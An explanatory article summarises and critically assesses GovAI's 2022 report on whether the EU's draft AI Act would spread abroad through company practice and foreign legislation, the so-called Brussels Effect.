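# GovAI's 2022 report on the Brussels Effect and artificial intelligence

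## What the report asked and the draft law it examined

In August 2022 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that works on AI policy, published *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report of about 90 pages by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung. The report examined whether the AI Act, a law on artificial intelligence that the European Union was then negotiating, would also change AI products and AI laws in the rest of the world. Siegmann was then a predoctoral fellow in economics at the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford, and Anderljung was GovAI's head of policy.

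Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's draft AI Act would have a Brussels Effect. They thought it likely that some companies would apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere, and that some governments would write similar rules of their own. They considered the effect on companies especially likely among large US technology firms with systems that the Act calls high-risk, such as hiring software and AI in medical devices. They also thought AI rules were more likely to spread from the EU than from the US or China. If they were right, a drafting mistake in the Act could be repeated in many other places, so they argued that the Act's quality mattered globally.

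The report made forecasts about the AI Act while it was still a draft, and its authors expected negotiations to take another one to two years. Because they could not yet observe behaviour under the Act, they reasoned from the incentives of companies and governments and from older EU law on data protection, product liability and product safety. Their summary table grades each part of the Act with words such as "likely", "plausibly" and "perhaps" rather than percentages, so it is easier to check whether the forecasts were right in direction than whether they were well calibrated.

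### The Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School set out the idea in a 2012 law review article, *The Brussels Effect*, and expanded it in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect: How the European Union Rules the World*. Bradford claims that the EU can regulate world markets without negotiating treaties or threatening anyone. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU standards, which are often the strictest in the world, and the market is so large and rich that few global companies can afford to leave it. The company could sell a different version in countries with laxer rules, but running two production lines costs money, and a product that satisfies the strictest regulator will often satisfy the others too. It may therefore settle on the EU standard for all its customers.

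Bradford built on an older observation about the United States. California has a large market and tends to adopt strict consumer and environmental rules, and companies that adapted their products for California sometimes found it cheaper to sell the same products in every state. Scholars called this the California Effect. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the argument, Bradford applies the same reasoning globally and tries to state the conditions under which it holds.

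In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview about the book, Bradford lists five conditions that must all hold. The last is that splitting production between markets is difficult, which Bradford says explains why some companies follow one rule worldwide while others take advantage of weaker regulation abroad. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* (2013), a news item about the article, summarises the finding less conditionally, as companies choosing the EU's standard "in most cases". Siegmann and Anderljung rework Bradford's conditions into five factors, and most of their argument about companies depends on how AI products score on them.

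Both Bradford and the GovAI authors divide the Brussels Effect in two.

A **de facto effect** occurs when companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it. Bradford writes that few Americans know that EU regulations determine the make-up they put on in the morning. For example, a cosmetics company might drop an ingredient to satisfy EU law, then sell the new formula in the United States too because a separate American formula is not worth the trouble.

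A **de jure effect** occurs when other governments adopt rules because of the EU's example or influence. Privacy law is the familiar case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2018 (GDPR) gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them, including a right to have it erased. Siegmann and Anderljung note that six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted similar rules by the time of the GovAI report.

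In Bradford's 2014 account, a de facto effect leads to a de jure one when exporters that have already paid to meet EU standards lobby their home governments to impose the same standards on domestic competitors. But Bradford notes that companies often follow EU rules while their own governments keep different laws, and cites US competition, privacy and food safety law as examples.

Siegmann and Anderljung use the term more loosely than Bradford does. They call any spread of EU regulation beyond the EU a Brussels Effect, whether it results from market forces or something else, such as diplomacy or imitation. They also count partial effects, as when a company extends only its EU record-keeping practices to other markets or a government borrows only part of the Act. This seems a sensible way to study a long and varied law, but it makes "likely for parts of the regime" a weaker claim than a reader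 of Bradford might first assume. For de jure effects, Siegmann and Anderljung concede that it is hard to tell whether the EU caused another country to pass a similar law or both were responding to the same problem.

Bradford had described the EU's influence abroad as largely an accidental by-product of building a single market at home, but the EU sought that influence more deliberately with the AI Act. Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called for a GDPR for AI in 2019, and when the Commission presented its draft in 2021, it wrote that the law would strengthen the EU's role in shaping "global norms and standards".

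### The Commission's draft of April 2021

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 21 April. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts legislation. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend and adopt it.

The draft sorted AI systems into four tiers of risk and attached heavier duties to the higher tiers.

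| Tier | What it covered | What the Commission proposed | Maximum fine for a company (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Harmful manipulation by subliminal techniques or by exploiting age or disability; social scoring by public authorities; police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions | A ban | €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
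| High risk | AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and machinery; systems for listed uses in eight areas, such as hiring and border control | Product requirements and a conformity assessment before sale | €20 million or 4%; for breaches of the data requirements, €30 million or 6% |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | €20 million or 4% |
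| Minimal risk | Everything else | Voluntary codes of conduct | None |

The draft law set a smaller fine, up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, for companies that gave the authorities false or incomplete information. The top rate for any fine in the final Act is 7% of turnover, according to *CHAPTER XII*, Hannes Snellman's copy of the chapter on penalties.

Most of the draft dealt with the high-risk tier, and a system could fall into that tier in two ways. It could be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed an independent safety check under EU law. Or it could have a use on a list that the Commission attached to the draft. The list covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic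 processes. The Commission could later add uses within those areas. The employment area looked especially large to Siegmann and Anderljung, who read it as covering nearly all gig-economy companies, such as Uber and Deliveroo, because their software allocates work to people.

Providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, had to do roughly the following:

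- run a risk management system that identifies risks, reduces them and tells users about what remains;
- meet standards for the data used in training and testing;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep records of its operation;
- explain to users how the system functions, and design it so that a person can oversee it and stop it;
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
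- monitor the system after sale.

Before selling the system in the EU, the provider had to show through a conformity assessment that it met the requirements, and then attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. For most of the listed uses, the provider could do this assessment itself. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the draft, justifies this by citing a shortage of people with the expertise to audit AI. The exception was remote biometric identification, which required an outside assessor. AI in regulated products went through the independent checks that already applied to those products.

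Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that high-risk products make up 5–15% of the EU market for AI. The rest of the market would have faced at most a transparency duty, apart from the few practices the draft banned. Any Brussels Effect from the main product requirements would therefore start with a fairly small part of the market, though that part includes some of the uses people worry about most.

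The cost per system was uncertain. The Commission estimated in its impact assessment that the law would add 6–10% to the investment in a high-risk system, including the cost of proving compliance. It called this a theoretical maximum because the estimate assumed that companies were not already doing any of what the law would require. A study ordered by the Commission put the cost at up to 17% of development costs. The Commission's memorandum describes the requirements as already standard practice for many diligent companies, which, if true, would lower the real cost.

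The draft's wording was still unsettled. Article 10, for example, required that training, validation and testing data be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Siegmann and Anderljung point out that no large dataset is free of errors, and Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all objected that the requirement was sometimes unnecessary and sometimes impossible to meet. A breach of Article 10 carried the top fine, the same as for a banned practice. The draft's preamble contained a milder version of the requirement, and in early 2022 the French presidency of the Council proposed asking for error-free data only "to the best extent possible". Whether companies would adopt such a rule worldwide depended a good deal on the final wording.

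### Foreign companies under the draft

The draft applied directly to many companies outside the EU. Article 2 covered any provider that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider was based. It also covered providers and users in non-EU countries whenever "the output produced by the system is used in the Union".

The preamble gives an example of the output rule. A company in the EU hires a contractor abroad for a task that involves a high-risk AI system. The contractor receives data from the EU, runs the system on its own computers and sends back the results. Nobody has sold or operated the system in the EU, but its results affect people there. The Commission wanted the law to apply here, since companies could otherwise avoid the law by having the system run outside the EU.

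This legal reach differs from the de facto effect, though discussions of the AI Act's global influence can easily confuse the two. Suppose a company in Ohio sells software that ranks job applicants. When an employer in Lyon uses the rankings, the company is legally required to meet the Act's requirements, so its compliance there is not a de facto effect. When an employer in Texas uses the software to fill a post in Texas, the Act does not apply and the company may sell any version it likes. Siegmann and Anderljung are asking about the sale in Texas. If the company sells the EU-compliant version there too, although no American law requires it, that is a de facto effect.

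The Commission set fines as a share of worldwide turnover, so a company with small European sales and large American ones could face a heavy penalty for breaking the rules in Europe. The fines did not extend the rules to sales in America.

### What the authors left out

Siegmann and Anderljung worked mostly from the Commission's text and did not examine whether the amendments that the Parliament and the Council were discussing would spread more or less easily. They did consider planned changes to the EU's rules on liability for harm caused by AI, which the Commission had not yet proposed.

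Siegmann and Anderljung also set aside two other EU laws that were close to adoption. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms may use their market power, for instance to favour their own products in search results. The Digital Services Act deals mainly with how large platforms moderate content, and obliges them to disclose some details of how their algorithms work. Siegmann and Anderljung say these two laws could change how big technology companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. They offer only the hypothesis that much of these laws' content would stay in Europe, because a company can run different pricing or ranking policies in different places at little cost.

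The report's central cases are medical devices, software that manages workers, biometric systems and legal technology, rather than frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified a system by its intended purpose, and a model that can both draft a poem and screen a job application has no single purpose. Siegmann and Anderljung, who call such models "foundation models" or "general AI systems", discuss them as a possible further case, partly because they foresaw that legislators might add rules for them. But they were writing three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, about a draft that was more than a year old.

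## The case that companies would apply EU rules outside Europe

Siegmann and Anderljung treat the de facto effect as the result of two business decisions. When the EU tightens its rules, a multinational company must decide whether the EU market is still worth serving. If it stays, it must choose between selling the EU-compliant product everywhere (non-differentiation) and keeping a non-compliant version for other countries (differentiation). A de facto effect occurs only if the company stays and sells one product. In practice, a company makes both decisions together, because Europe may be worth serving with one product but not with two, or the reverse.

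### When one product pays better than two

For a company that stays, the choice depends on profits outside the EU. Selling one product is more profitable if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

Here R₁ and R₂ are the revenues outside the EU from the compliant product and a non-compliant one, respectively. V₁ and V₂ are the two products' variable compliance costs, meaning costs that grow with sales, such as wages for people who oversee the system. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and D is the duplication cost, or the extra cost of developing and maintaining two products.

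The fixed cost of meeting EU rules appears on neither side, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe. F appears only on the right because Siegmann and Anderljung assume that a product that meets EU law also meets every other country's. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and that it fails if another country's rules conflict with the EU's. They also mostly set aside the cost of proving compliance outside the EU. Including it would tend to favour selling one product, because the company could reuse its paperwork.

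An invented example shows how much D matters. Suppose a company sells hiring software. Outside the EU, it could earn 100 from a non-compliant version, or 95 from the compliant one, which customers there like slightly less.

| Choice | Profit outside the EU |
|---|---|
| One compliant product | 95 − 4 = 91 |
| Two products that split early, with separate training data and models | 100 − 1 − 2 − 10 = 87 |
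| Two products that split late, with different settings on the same model | 100 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 96 |

A company does better selling the EU-compliant version everywhere if the products have to split early in development, but better selling two versions if they can split late. The two options break even when duplication costs 6.

The EU's share of the world market matters, not just its absolute size. If sales outside the EU doubled, revenues and variable costs there would double but F and D would not. One product would then earn 190 − 8 = 182, and two products with an early split would earn 200 − 2 − 2 − 10 = 186, so even the company with the expensive split would keep two versions.

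### The five factors

Siegmann and Anderljung group the influences on these decisions into five categories: market properties, stringency, regulatory capacity, inelastic demand and supply, and the cost of differentiation. They broaden Bradford's condition of market size to market properties, which also include how international and how concentrated an industry is. They break regulatory capacity and inelasticity into several components each. They also replace Bradford's last condition, that a company cannot easily divide its production, with a comparison of costs. This is more useful because most AI products can be divided at some price.

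A large EU market makes leaving it expensive for companies. Nobody had a rigorous figure for the EU's share of the AI market, so Siegmann and Anderljung compare three rough ones. The market research firm IDC put European spending on AI at about $17 billion in 2021, or 20% of the $85 billion spent worldwide, but its European figure includes non-EU countries such as Norway and Switzerland. The Commission arrived at 22% by assuming that the EU's share of AI would match its share of software. The third estimate, 15%, is based on the EU's share of world GDP. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude that the true share is probably no lower than 15%. But at the end of the same chapter they give a range of "5 to 20%", although the three estimates run from 15% to 22%.

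Companies are also more likely to apply EU rules outside Europe if they sell worldwide. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, had a strong de facto effect because chemicals companies sell worldwide, while EU rules on metals had none because most metals companies sell within one region. Large technology companies, like chemicals companies, sell worldwide. EU rules are also more likely to spread when a few large companies dominate a market, since they can more easily settle on the same approach and avoid losing customers to a less scrupulous rival. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide. However, many of the uses that the draft classes as high-risk are in government or in industries that work country by country.

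EU rules must also be stricter than local ones in at least some respect, or companies abroad would have nothing to change. Siegmann and Anderljung expected US rules to be laxer, partly because the White House budget office had told federal agencies in 2020 to avoid a precautionary approach to AI. Their polling evidence is less convincing because it compares answers to different questions in different polls. In 2019, 64% of European respondents thought the EU had regulated big technology companies too little, and 48% of Americans wanted more regulation. When people in both places were asked whether robots and AI require careful management, 88% of Europeans and 82% of Americans agreed. China might regulate private companies more strictly than the EU, but many global companies already make separate products for China, so Chinese rules would be less likely to spread this way.

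Regulatory capacity covers expertise, consistent rules across member states, the power to punish violations, and regulating before other countries do. Skilled regulators can write rules that cost less to follow. Moving first helps because companies that have already paid to meet EU rules have more reason to keep following them when other countries legislate.

Siegmann and Anderljung are least sure about enforcement, which matters because companies that can ignore the rules in Europe would have no compliant product to sell elsewhere. The Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people to enforce the law. Most providers would assess themselves, and the authorities would not have to investigate citizens' complaints. GDPR enforcement was mixed. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, but the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that year that 98%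 of major cases referred to Ireland, where several of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved.

Demand is inelastic when buyers keep buying despite a higher price or lower quality. European consumers will not move abroad to escape the AI Act, though a manufacturer might build its next factory elsewhere. Customers outside the EU have more choice because they can buy non-compliant products from other companies. R₁ therefore depends heavily on whether they see EU compliance as a sign of quality. They might, because buyers often cannot tell whether a hiring system discriminates, even after using it, and a trusted mark would help them judge. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand already treat the CE mark as a sign of quality, but customers elsewhere may object to paying more or losing features.

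The supply of AI products in Europe can also fall if companies delay launches there or invest elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung cite venture capitalists who put the average AI company's profit margin at 50–60%. They reason that a 10% rise in costs, the top of the Commission's estimate for high-risk systems, could reduce that margin to 40–50%. This seems to overstate the loss, because if costs are 40–50% of revenue, raising them by 10% reduces the margin by only 4 or 5 percentage points. Large companies would probably stay in Europe despite the added cost, though Siegmann and Anderljung worry more about small ones, which have no compliance department to handle the work.

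### Early and late forks

The cost of differentiation depends mainly on how early in development the EU and non-EU versions have to separate. A developer designs a system, collects data, trains a model on it, perhaps fine-tunes the model (trains it a little more on data for a particular task), tests it, and builds an interface for users. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split near the start of this process **early forking**. If EU law requires more representative training data, for example, a company that wants two versions may have to collect two datasets and train two models. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about $4.6 million. The company would also lose some of the economies of scale that make AI profitable, since one trained model can serve a very large number of customers at little extra cost.

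Splitting a product into EU and non-EU versions costs much less when it happens late in development. When the rules on driver assistance systems changed in Europe in 2018, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. This case fits the theory poorly, because cars have high fixed costs and were one of the classic examples of the California Effect. Tesla could split its product cheaply because the rule affected a feature controlled by software.

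Even when maintaining separate versions for the EU and elsewhere would be expensive, variable costs can make a single product unattractive. Social media companies, for example, need more moderators as they gain users, and Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000, according to a 2021 report. The draft's requirements for human oversight and monitoring after sale could also add costs as a company expands if it had to hire more staff in every market. A company that already sells different versions in different regions also has less to gain from a single product, because it already bears the cost of maintaining them.

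### What companies did under the GDPR

The GDPR offered the most relevant record of how technology companies respond to EU law, and Siegmann and Anderljung conclude that it had a strong de facto effect. Their main figure comes from a 2019 Princeton undergraduate thesis, which found that 58% of popular websites gave US users the right both to have their data erased and to take it to another service. They add that Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, which put pressure on Australian software companies with no European customers. As a counter-example, they note that when WhatsApp introduced a compulsory privacy update in January 2021, it applied some of the most criticised parts only to users outside Europe.

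Other research suggests a weaker effect. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages over two years from November 2017, a period that includes the GDPR's start. Most US online services gave European consumers more protection than American consumers. A summary of the study on ProMarket, a website about competition and regulation, describes Google's and Facebook's decisions to introduce GDPR-style policies worldwide as outliers, and says that online services can generally treat users differently by country at low cost.

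These findings can both be true, since a website may offer Americans two of the GDPR's rights and still give Europeans more. But Frankenreiter's result weakens the claim that EU privacy rules spread because differentiation is costly. It is less relevant to AI requirements that would affect training, because showing users a different privacy policy is much cheaper than training another model.

Siegmann and Anderljung warn against relying on the comparison with the GDPR. The GDPR applies to organisations anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU or monitor them there, so it covers more foreign business than the draft AI Act did. It also governs how companies collect and manage data, which is where Siegmann and Anderljung think early forks occur. Both features should have made the GDPR spread more easily than the AI Act would. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial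 Intelligence* (2025) indeed finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media.

### Which systems and requirements would spread

Siegmann and Anderljung are more cautious when applying the five factors to particular parts of the draft than they are about the AI industry as a whole.

| Part of the draft | De facto effect? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely | Whether the Act adds new requirements to existing safety law |
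| Worker management, including hiring | Plausible | Whether customers see compliance as a benefit, and how regional the industry is |
| Remote biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | Whether EU rules become the accepted standard for sensitive uses |
| General AI systems and foundation models | Likely for some | The final law, the size of the high-risk market, and whether compliance needs an early fork |
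| Government uses, infrastructure, education and credit scoring | Unlikely | Whether global companies come to supply these systems |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some | Whether customers value disclosure |
| Ban on manipulation | Perhaps | Whether it covers recommendation algorithms |
| Bans on social scoring and real-time biometric identification | Unlikely | Whether the bans damage the reputation of companies that sell such systems abroad |

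Medical devices are the strongest case. Manufacturers usually design one product to satisfy both EU and US rules, which gives them access to many other markets. Studies of safety and effectiveness account for much of the development cost, and a company that changed a device for one market might have to repeat them. The case for machinery is less certain, because the buyers are often manufacturers who could move production to a country with laxer rules.

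Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure whether companies would apply EU rules outside Europe to software that manages workers. They noted that bad publicity gives companies a reason to adopt stricter standards everywhere, and cited the criticism of Amazon after news broke that its CV-screening system favoured men. But the signs of a good employee may differ between countries, in which case companies would train or fine-tune separate systems anyway. They thought a single product for all countries was more likely on international platforms such as LinkedIn. Alex Engler made the same point about LinkedIn in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), but expected a limited effect overall.

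Border agencies, police forces and courts tend to prefer AI developed within their own jurisdiction, and national companies do most credit scoring because financial rules differ between countries. An EU-compliant credit-scoring system may therefore never be sold in Texas. This excludes much of the high-risk list from the Brussels Effect, regardless of how strict the rules are or how expensive it is to make separate versions of a product for the EU and other markets.

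Disclosure rules are different because a company can cheaply comply either everywhere or only in Europe. It can add a line of text telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot, and it can show that line only to visitors with European internet addresses. The result depends almost entirely on revenue. Disclosure will spread if customers elsewhere distrust companies that hide their chatbots, but it may not if they find the notice off-putting. Siegmann and Anderljung are not quite consistent about the effect they expect. In their summary table, they call an effect "likely for some" disclosure rules, but elsewhere they expect only a very weak one. They looked for evidence from a 2018 Californian law that requires some bots to identify themselves, and found no study of whether it had changed practice outside California.

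Siegmann and Anderljung think that the accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and documentation requirements for high-risk systems are reasonably likely to spread. Once engineers have made a model more robust for Europe, the company has little reason to sell a weaker one elsewhere, and it can reuse documentation at almost no cost. Risk management could spread because setting up a system is largely a fixed cost. A study for the Commission put the cost of the related quality management system at €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. Risk management could also have an indirect effect, because if a company finds a fault in its European product, an American court may expect it to have known that the same fault existed in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung speculate that some companies might keep their products separate to avoid this.

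The data requirements could encourage companies either to offer a single product worldwide or to build a separate one for Europe. They affect an early stage of development, which favours a single product. But the draft also required training data to reflect the geographical setting in which a system would operate. On a strict reading, a company would have to train its European system on European data and need a different system for other markets.

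### Foundation models

Foundation models are expensive to train but cheap to reuse, so training a separate version for Europe would add a large cost. They could also bring EU requirements into markets that otherwise seem regional. A government agency may buy its software from a local company, but if that software runs on an American company's model, any change to the model will affect the agency too.

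Because the Commission's draft had no rules for these models, Siegmann and Anderljung consider four ways in which a developer might come to meet the high-risk requirements:

- the final Act could impose requirements on the developer directly;
- customers could demand compliance in their contracts;
- the developer could comply to improve its reputation;
- the developer could offer its own system for a high-risk use, and so take on the duties of a provider.

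The proposed rules were still changing while the report was being written. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed that a general-purpose system should count as high-risk only if its provider explicitly intended it for a high-risk use. In May 2022 the French presidency instead proposed duties for providers whose general-purpose systems might be used in high-risk applications. These providers would have had to manage risks, meet the data requirements, write technical documentation and instructions, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They would also have had to pass a lighter conformity assessment, monitor their systems after sale, and give customers the information they needed to comply with the rules themselves.

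Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was plausible for some large companies' models if something like the French text became law. The text exempted small and medium-sized companies, as well as providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 already prohibited applications that help decide who gets credit, a job or housing. A developer could therefore avoid the duties by giving up some customers, though this would become less attractive as the market for high-risk uses grew.

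Contracts could lead developers of foundation models to meet the Act's requirements without a new rule for those models. For example, a company that uses GPT-3 to summarise job candidates' answers has a high-risk hiring system. It must document how the system was trained, and it needs much of that information from the model's developer. If the developer can meet a requirement more cheaply than its customers can, both sides benefit if the developer agrees to comply and charges more. As for reputation, Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that some widely available models may already have met many of the high-risk requirements, but they give no evidence for this. If it was true, the Act would have required fewer changes to those models.

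None of these routes guarantees that a developer would change the model it sells outside Europe. If a hiring company can meet the accuracy requirement by fine-tuning the model on suitable data, or by filtering its outputs, it can do so for European customers alone and leave the underlying model unchanged. This is a late fork, like the one that cost 1 in the invented example. If the problem comes from the original training data, or if later adjustments do not work reliably, the developer has to change the training itself, and would then have good reason to sell the resulting model everywhere. The French text made changes to training more likely by including the data requirements, which apply to training directly. For requirements about a model's behaviour, Siegmann and Anderljung considered it largely an empirical question whether later adjustments would be enough, and researchers were still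 testing how far fine-tuning could go.

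## The case that governments would copy EU rules, and its use in AI safety

A company whose hiring system in Texas doesn't comply with EU rules may still have to change it if Texas or the US Congress passes a law like the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung find this copying by governments, the de jure effect, harder to predict than companies' behaviour. In their summary they call it likely for parts of the EU regime, but in the chapter on it they call it only plausible and "far from certain".

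Even once another government has passed a similar law, the similarity does not prove EU influence, especially in AI, where many governments are facing the same new problems at once. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest checking who acted first and tracing how the EU exerted its influence. The order of events can mislead, though, because a law can shape foreign debates while it is still a draft.

Privacy law offers a better test. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf identified ten features of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive that earlier international privacy agreements lacked. In a 2012 study of 33 privacy laws outside Europe, he found at least seven of these features in 19 laws and at least nine in 13. Siegmann and Anderljung also write that all 75 non-European privacy laws contain at least seven, and do not explain the difference. Governments working independently would probably not have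 chosen so many of the same features. None of the ten features was in the 1981 privacy convention of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with more members that some scholars credit instead of the EU.

### Four channels

Siegmann and Anderljung expect most of the effect to come from governments copying the EU's blueprint. A government does this voluntarily because it thinks the rules will serve its goals. It may wait for evidence that the rules work, or copy them before there is any. Copying is more likely when the problem is already on the government's agenda, when the EU has acted first, and when the EU promotes its approach.

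The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, which covers harm from defective products, is one precedent. More than a dozen countries used it as a model, including Japan, Australia and China, which followed 7 to 15 years later. They may have preferred it to American liability law because it is shorter, clearer and leads to smaller payouts. But the copied law may have changed little in practice. In 2001 the Commission counted barely a hundred court decisions under the directive in fifteen years across the member states, and Siegmann and Anderljung found little evidence of litigation in the countries that had copied it. A foreign version of the AI Act could have as little effect.

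Some copying of the EU on AI was visible by 2022, but it involved principles rather than laws. In 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Many of the same ideas appeared in principles that 42 countries signed through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and New Zealand's AI Forum said that it had drawn on the EU guidelines. But principles are much easier for a government to adopt than legislation, and even EU members were slow to take up the language. Only five of the 17 national AI strategies that they published in the ten months or so after the guidelines mentioned trustworthy AI by name.

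Brazil was further along, with its lower house having approved an AI bill in September 2021. The member responsible for the bill named the EU's efforts as its main inspiration. Yet the bill created no new AI regulator and left much more to existing sector regulators than the EU's draft did.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought other governments would be more likely to copy the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems than its structure. Countries may disagree about which systems are risky, but each has to decide what a risky system must do, and the EU's answer would be one of the first available. Trade is another reason, since companies that export to Europe suffer if requirements conflict but care much less about which agency enforces them. They also saw a decent chance that liberal democracies would ban some of the same systems as the EU. They thought disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes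 were likely to spread too, but they credited this to California, whose bot law came first.

EU rules can also reach other countries through international bodies and agreements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards for use worldwide, and the EU has long had influence there, partly because its own standards system is more centralised than the American one. For example, ISO adopted European standards on machinery safety. The EU also signs mutual recognition agreements, in which each side accepts the other's safety checks for certain products. These give a partner a reason to raise its standards to the EU's level.

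Siegmann and Anderljung thought this channel was plausible for AI, mainly for the high-risk requirements, because standards bodies could build them into technical standards. One doubt was that the US and China had begun to treat AI standards as a matter of national security and were putting more effort into them. Another was that the EU, as one of the strictest participants, could be outvoted. ISO might then adopt a standard that was weaker than EU law and easier for other countries to follow.

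The evidence is thinnest for lobbying by companies that already comply. Such companies have a reason to want the same rules for their domestic competitors, as Bradford argued, and a government can adopt the rules at less cost if its companies already follow them. But Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear EU precedent, a scheme under which companies disclose the results of their environmental policies. Companies in the scheme promoted it together with the green movement, and ISO adopted a standard copied from it in 1996. Both were voluntary, so this precedent doesn't show companies persuading a foreign government to pass a law. Executives of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for an American equivalent of the GDPR after it took effect, but it was unclear how much lobbying followed. Siegmann and Anderljung expected AI companies that already applied EU rules worldwide to lobby in the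 same way, but were unsure whether the lobbying would succeed.

The last channel is conditionality, in which the EU gives countries with equivalent laws easier access to its market. Under the GDPR, companies can send personal data freely to a country once the Commission has judged its data protection adequate, and Japan strengthened its privacy law and then received such a judgement. The draft AI Act had no comparable provision and applied to fewer foreign companies than the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung call the channel "currently implausible" in their introduction, but in the main chapter they say they are unsure about it. The first view fits their reasoning better, because they say the channel needs either equivalence clauses or a law that applies to many foreign companies, and they expected neither.

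### Which governments would copy

Siegmann and Anderljung expected governments to copy EU rules mainly in countries that trade heavily with the EU, have less power than the US or China, and have no large AI companies of their own to object. New Zealand, for instance, had written the EU's conformity marking standards into its national law, especially in industries that export to Europe.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" considered a federal American law based on the AI Act unlikely. The US regulated risks more strictly than Europe from the 1960s until about 1990, but Europe then became stricter, and Washington has rarely copied the EU. It has also resisted direct pressure. American privacy law did not meet the EU's standard, but Washington twice negotiated arrangements that let companies move personal data out of Europe anyway. The EU's highest court struck them down in 2015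 and 2020. By 2015, 4,500 American companies had publicly accepted the privacy principles in the first arrangement, so companies may change their practices even where their government refuses to change the law.

American states were better candidates for copying EU rules. In 2018, California passed a privacy law with many similarities to the GDPR. Virginia passed one in 2021, although repeated attempts in Washington State failed. Reformers in California, Massachusetts and Maine had also cited EU chemicals law. If enough states adopted EU-like AI rules, companies might ask Congress for similar rules nationwide so that rivals in other states had to follow them too. Strict environmental rules had often spread from states to the federal government in this way. Siegmann and Anderljung call this perhaps the most plausible route to an EU-like federal law. But it requires several uncertain steps,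 and a federal version of California's bot law had already failed in committee.

China seemed more likely than the US to copy the EU. It had borrowed from EU law on chemicals, competition and the labelling of genetically modified food, and a former vice-minister of commerce had openly acknowledged the EU's influence on its competition law. China's 2021 privacy law gives citizens GDPR-like protection against companies but doesn't limit the state's use of their data. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to treat AI the same way, and not to copy any rule that restricted state surveillance or censorship. China also had less need to copy the EU than before, because it was writing its own rules. In March 2022 it adopted rules that let people turn off recommendation algorithms, and it had already proposed requiring anyone who makes a deepfake to get the consent of the person shown.

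Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to spread further than American or Chinese ones. They thought a "Washington Effect" on companies was unlikely because they expected American rules to be laxer than the EU's. They also thought a "Beijing Effect" on companies was unlikely, because companies offer separate products in China and could look complicit in censorship if they applied Chinese rules elsewhere. But Chinese companies might spread China's rules through the products they export, and governments that share the Chinese Communist Party's aims might copy its laws.

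### The argument for working on EU rules

The two authors had a practical reason for asking whether EU rules would spread. They wanted to know how much people could reduce the risks of advanced AI by working on EU policy. In a supplement to the report, they addressed the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. They set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

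1. EU rules will affect how advanced AI turns out, at least in the places where the rules apply.
2. People can improve those rules.
3. The rules will spread through the Brussels Effect.
4. If all this is true, people who want to shape AI's impact on the world should try to improve the rules.

They already thought the first, second and fourth claims were likely, and wrote the report because they were unsure about the third. The fourth still worried them somewhat, because other work might do much more good, especially if people could improve EU rules only slightly.

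The report only partly supports the third claim, and its support is weak for the systems that matter most to this argument. Its most confident forecasts are about products such as medical devices, whereas people who worry about advanced AI care more about general-purpose models, which the draft Act left out. The report describes whether the Act should cover general-purpose systems as a particularly important question in the negotiations. It also notes that anyone who had assumed full worldwide compliance with EU rules should now consider EU work less valuable.

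The authors thought, with perhaps 75% confidence, that a stronger Brussels Effect would be a good thing. Governments often fear that strict rules will hold back their AI industry, and they have less to fear if companies elsewhere follow similar rules. Common rules could also help AI developers in different countries agree on the risks. But countries would find it harder to correct a mistake they had all copied, and would experiment less with alternatives. The effect might also reach American companies more than Chinese ones. The authors did not explain how they had weighed these points, so the 75% is probably best read as an overall impression.

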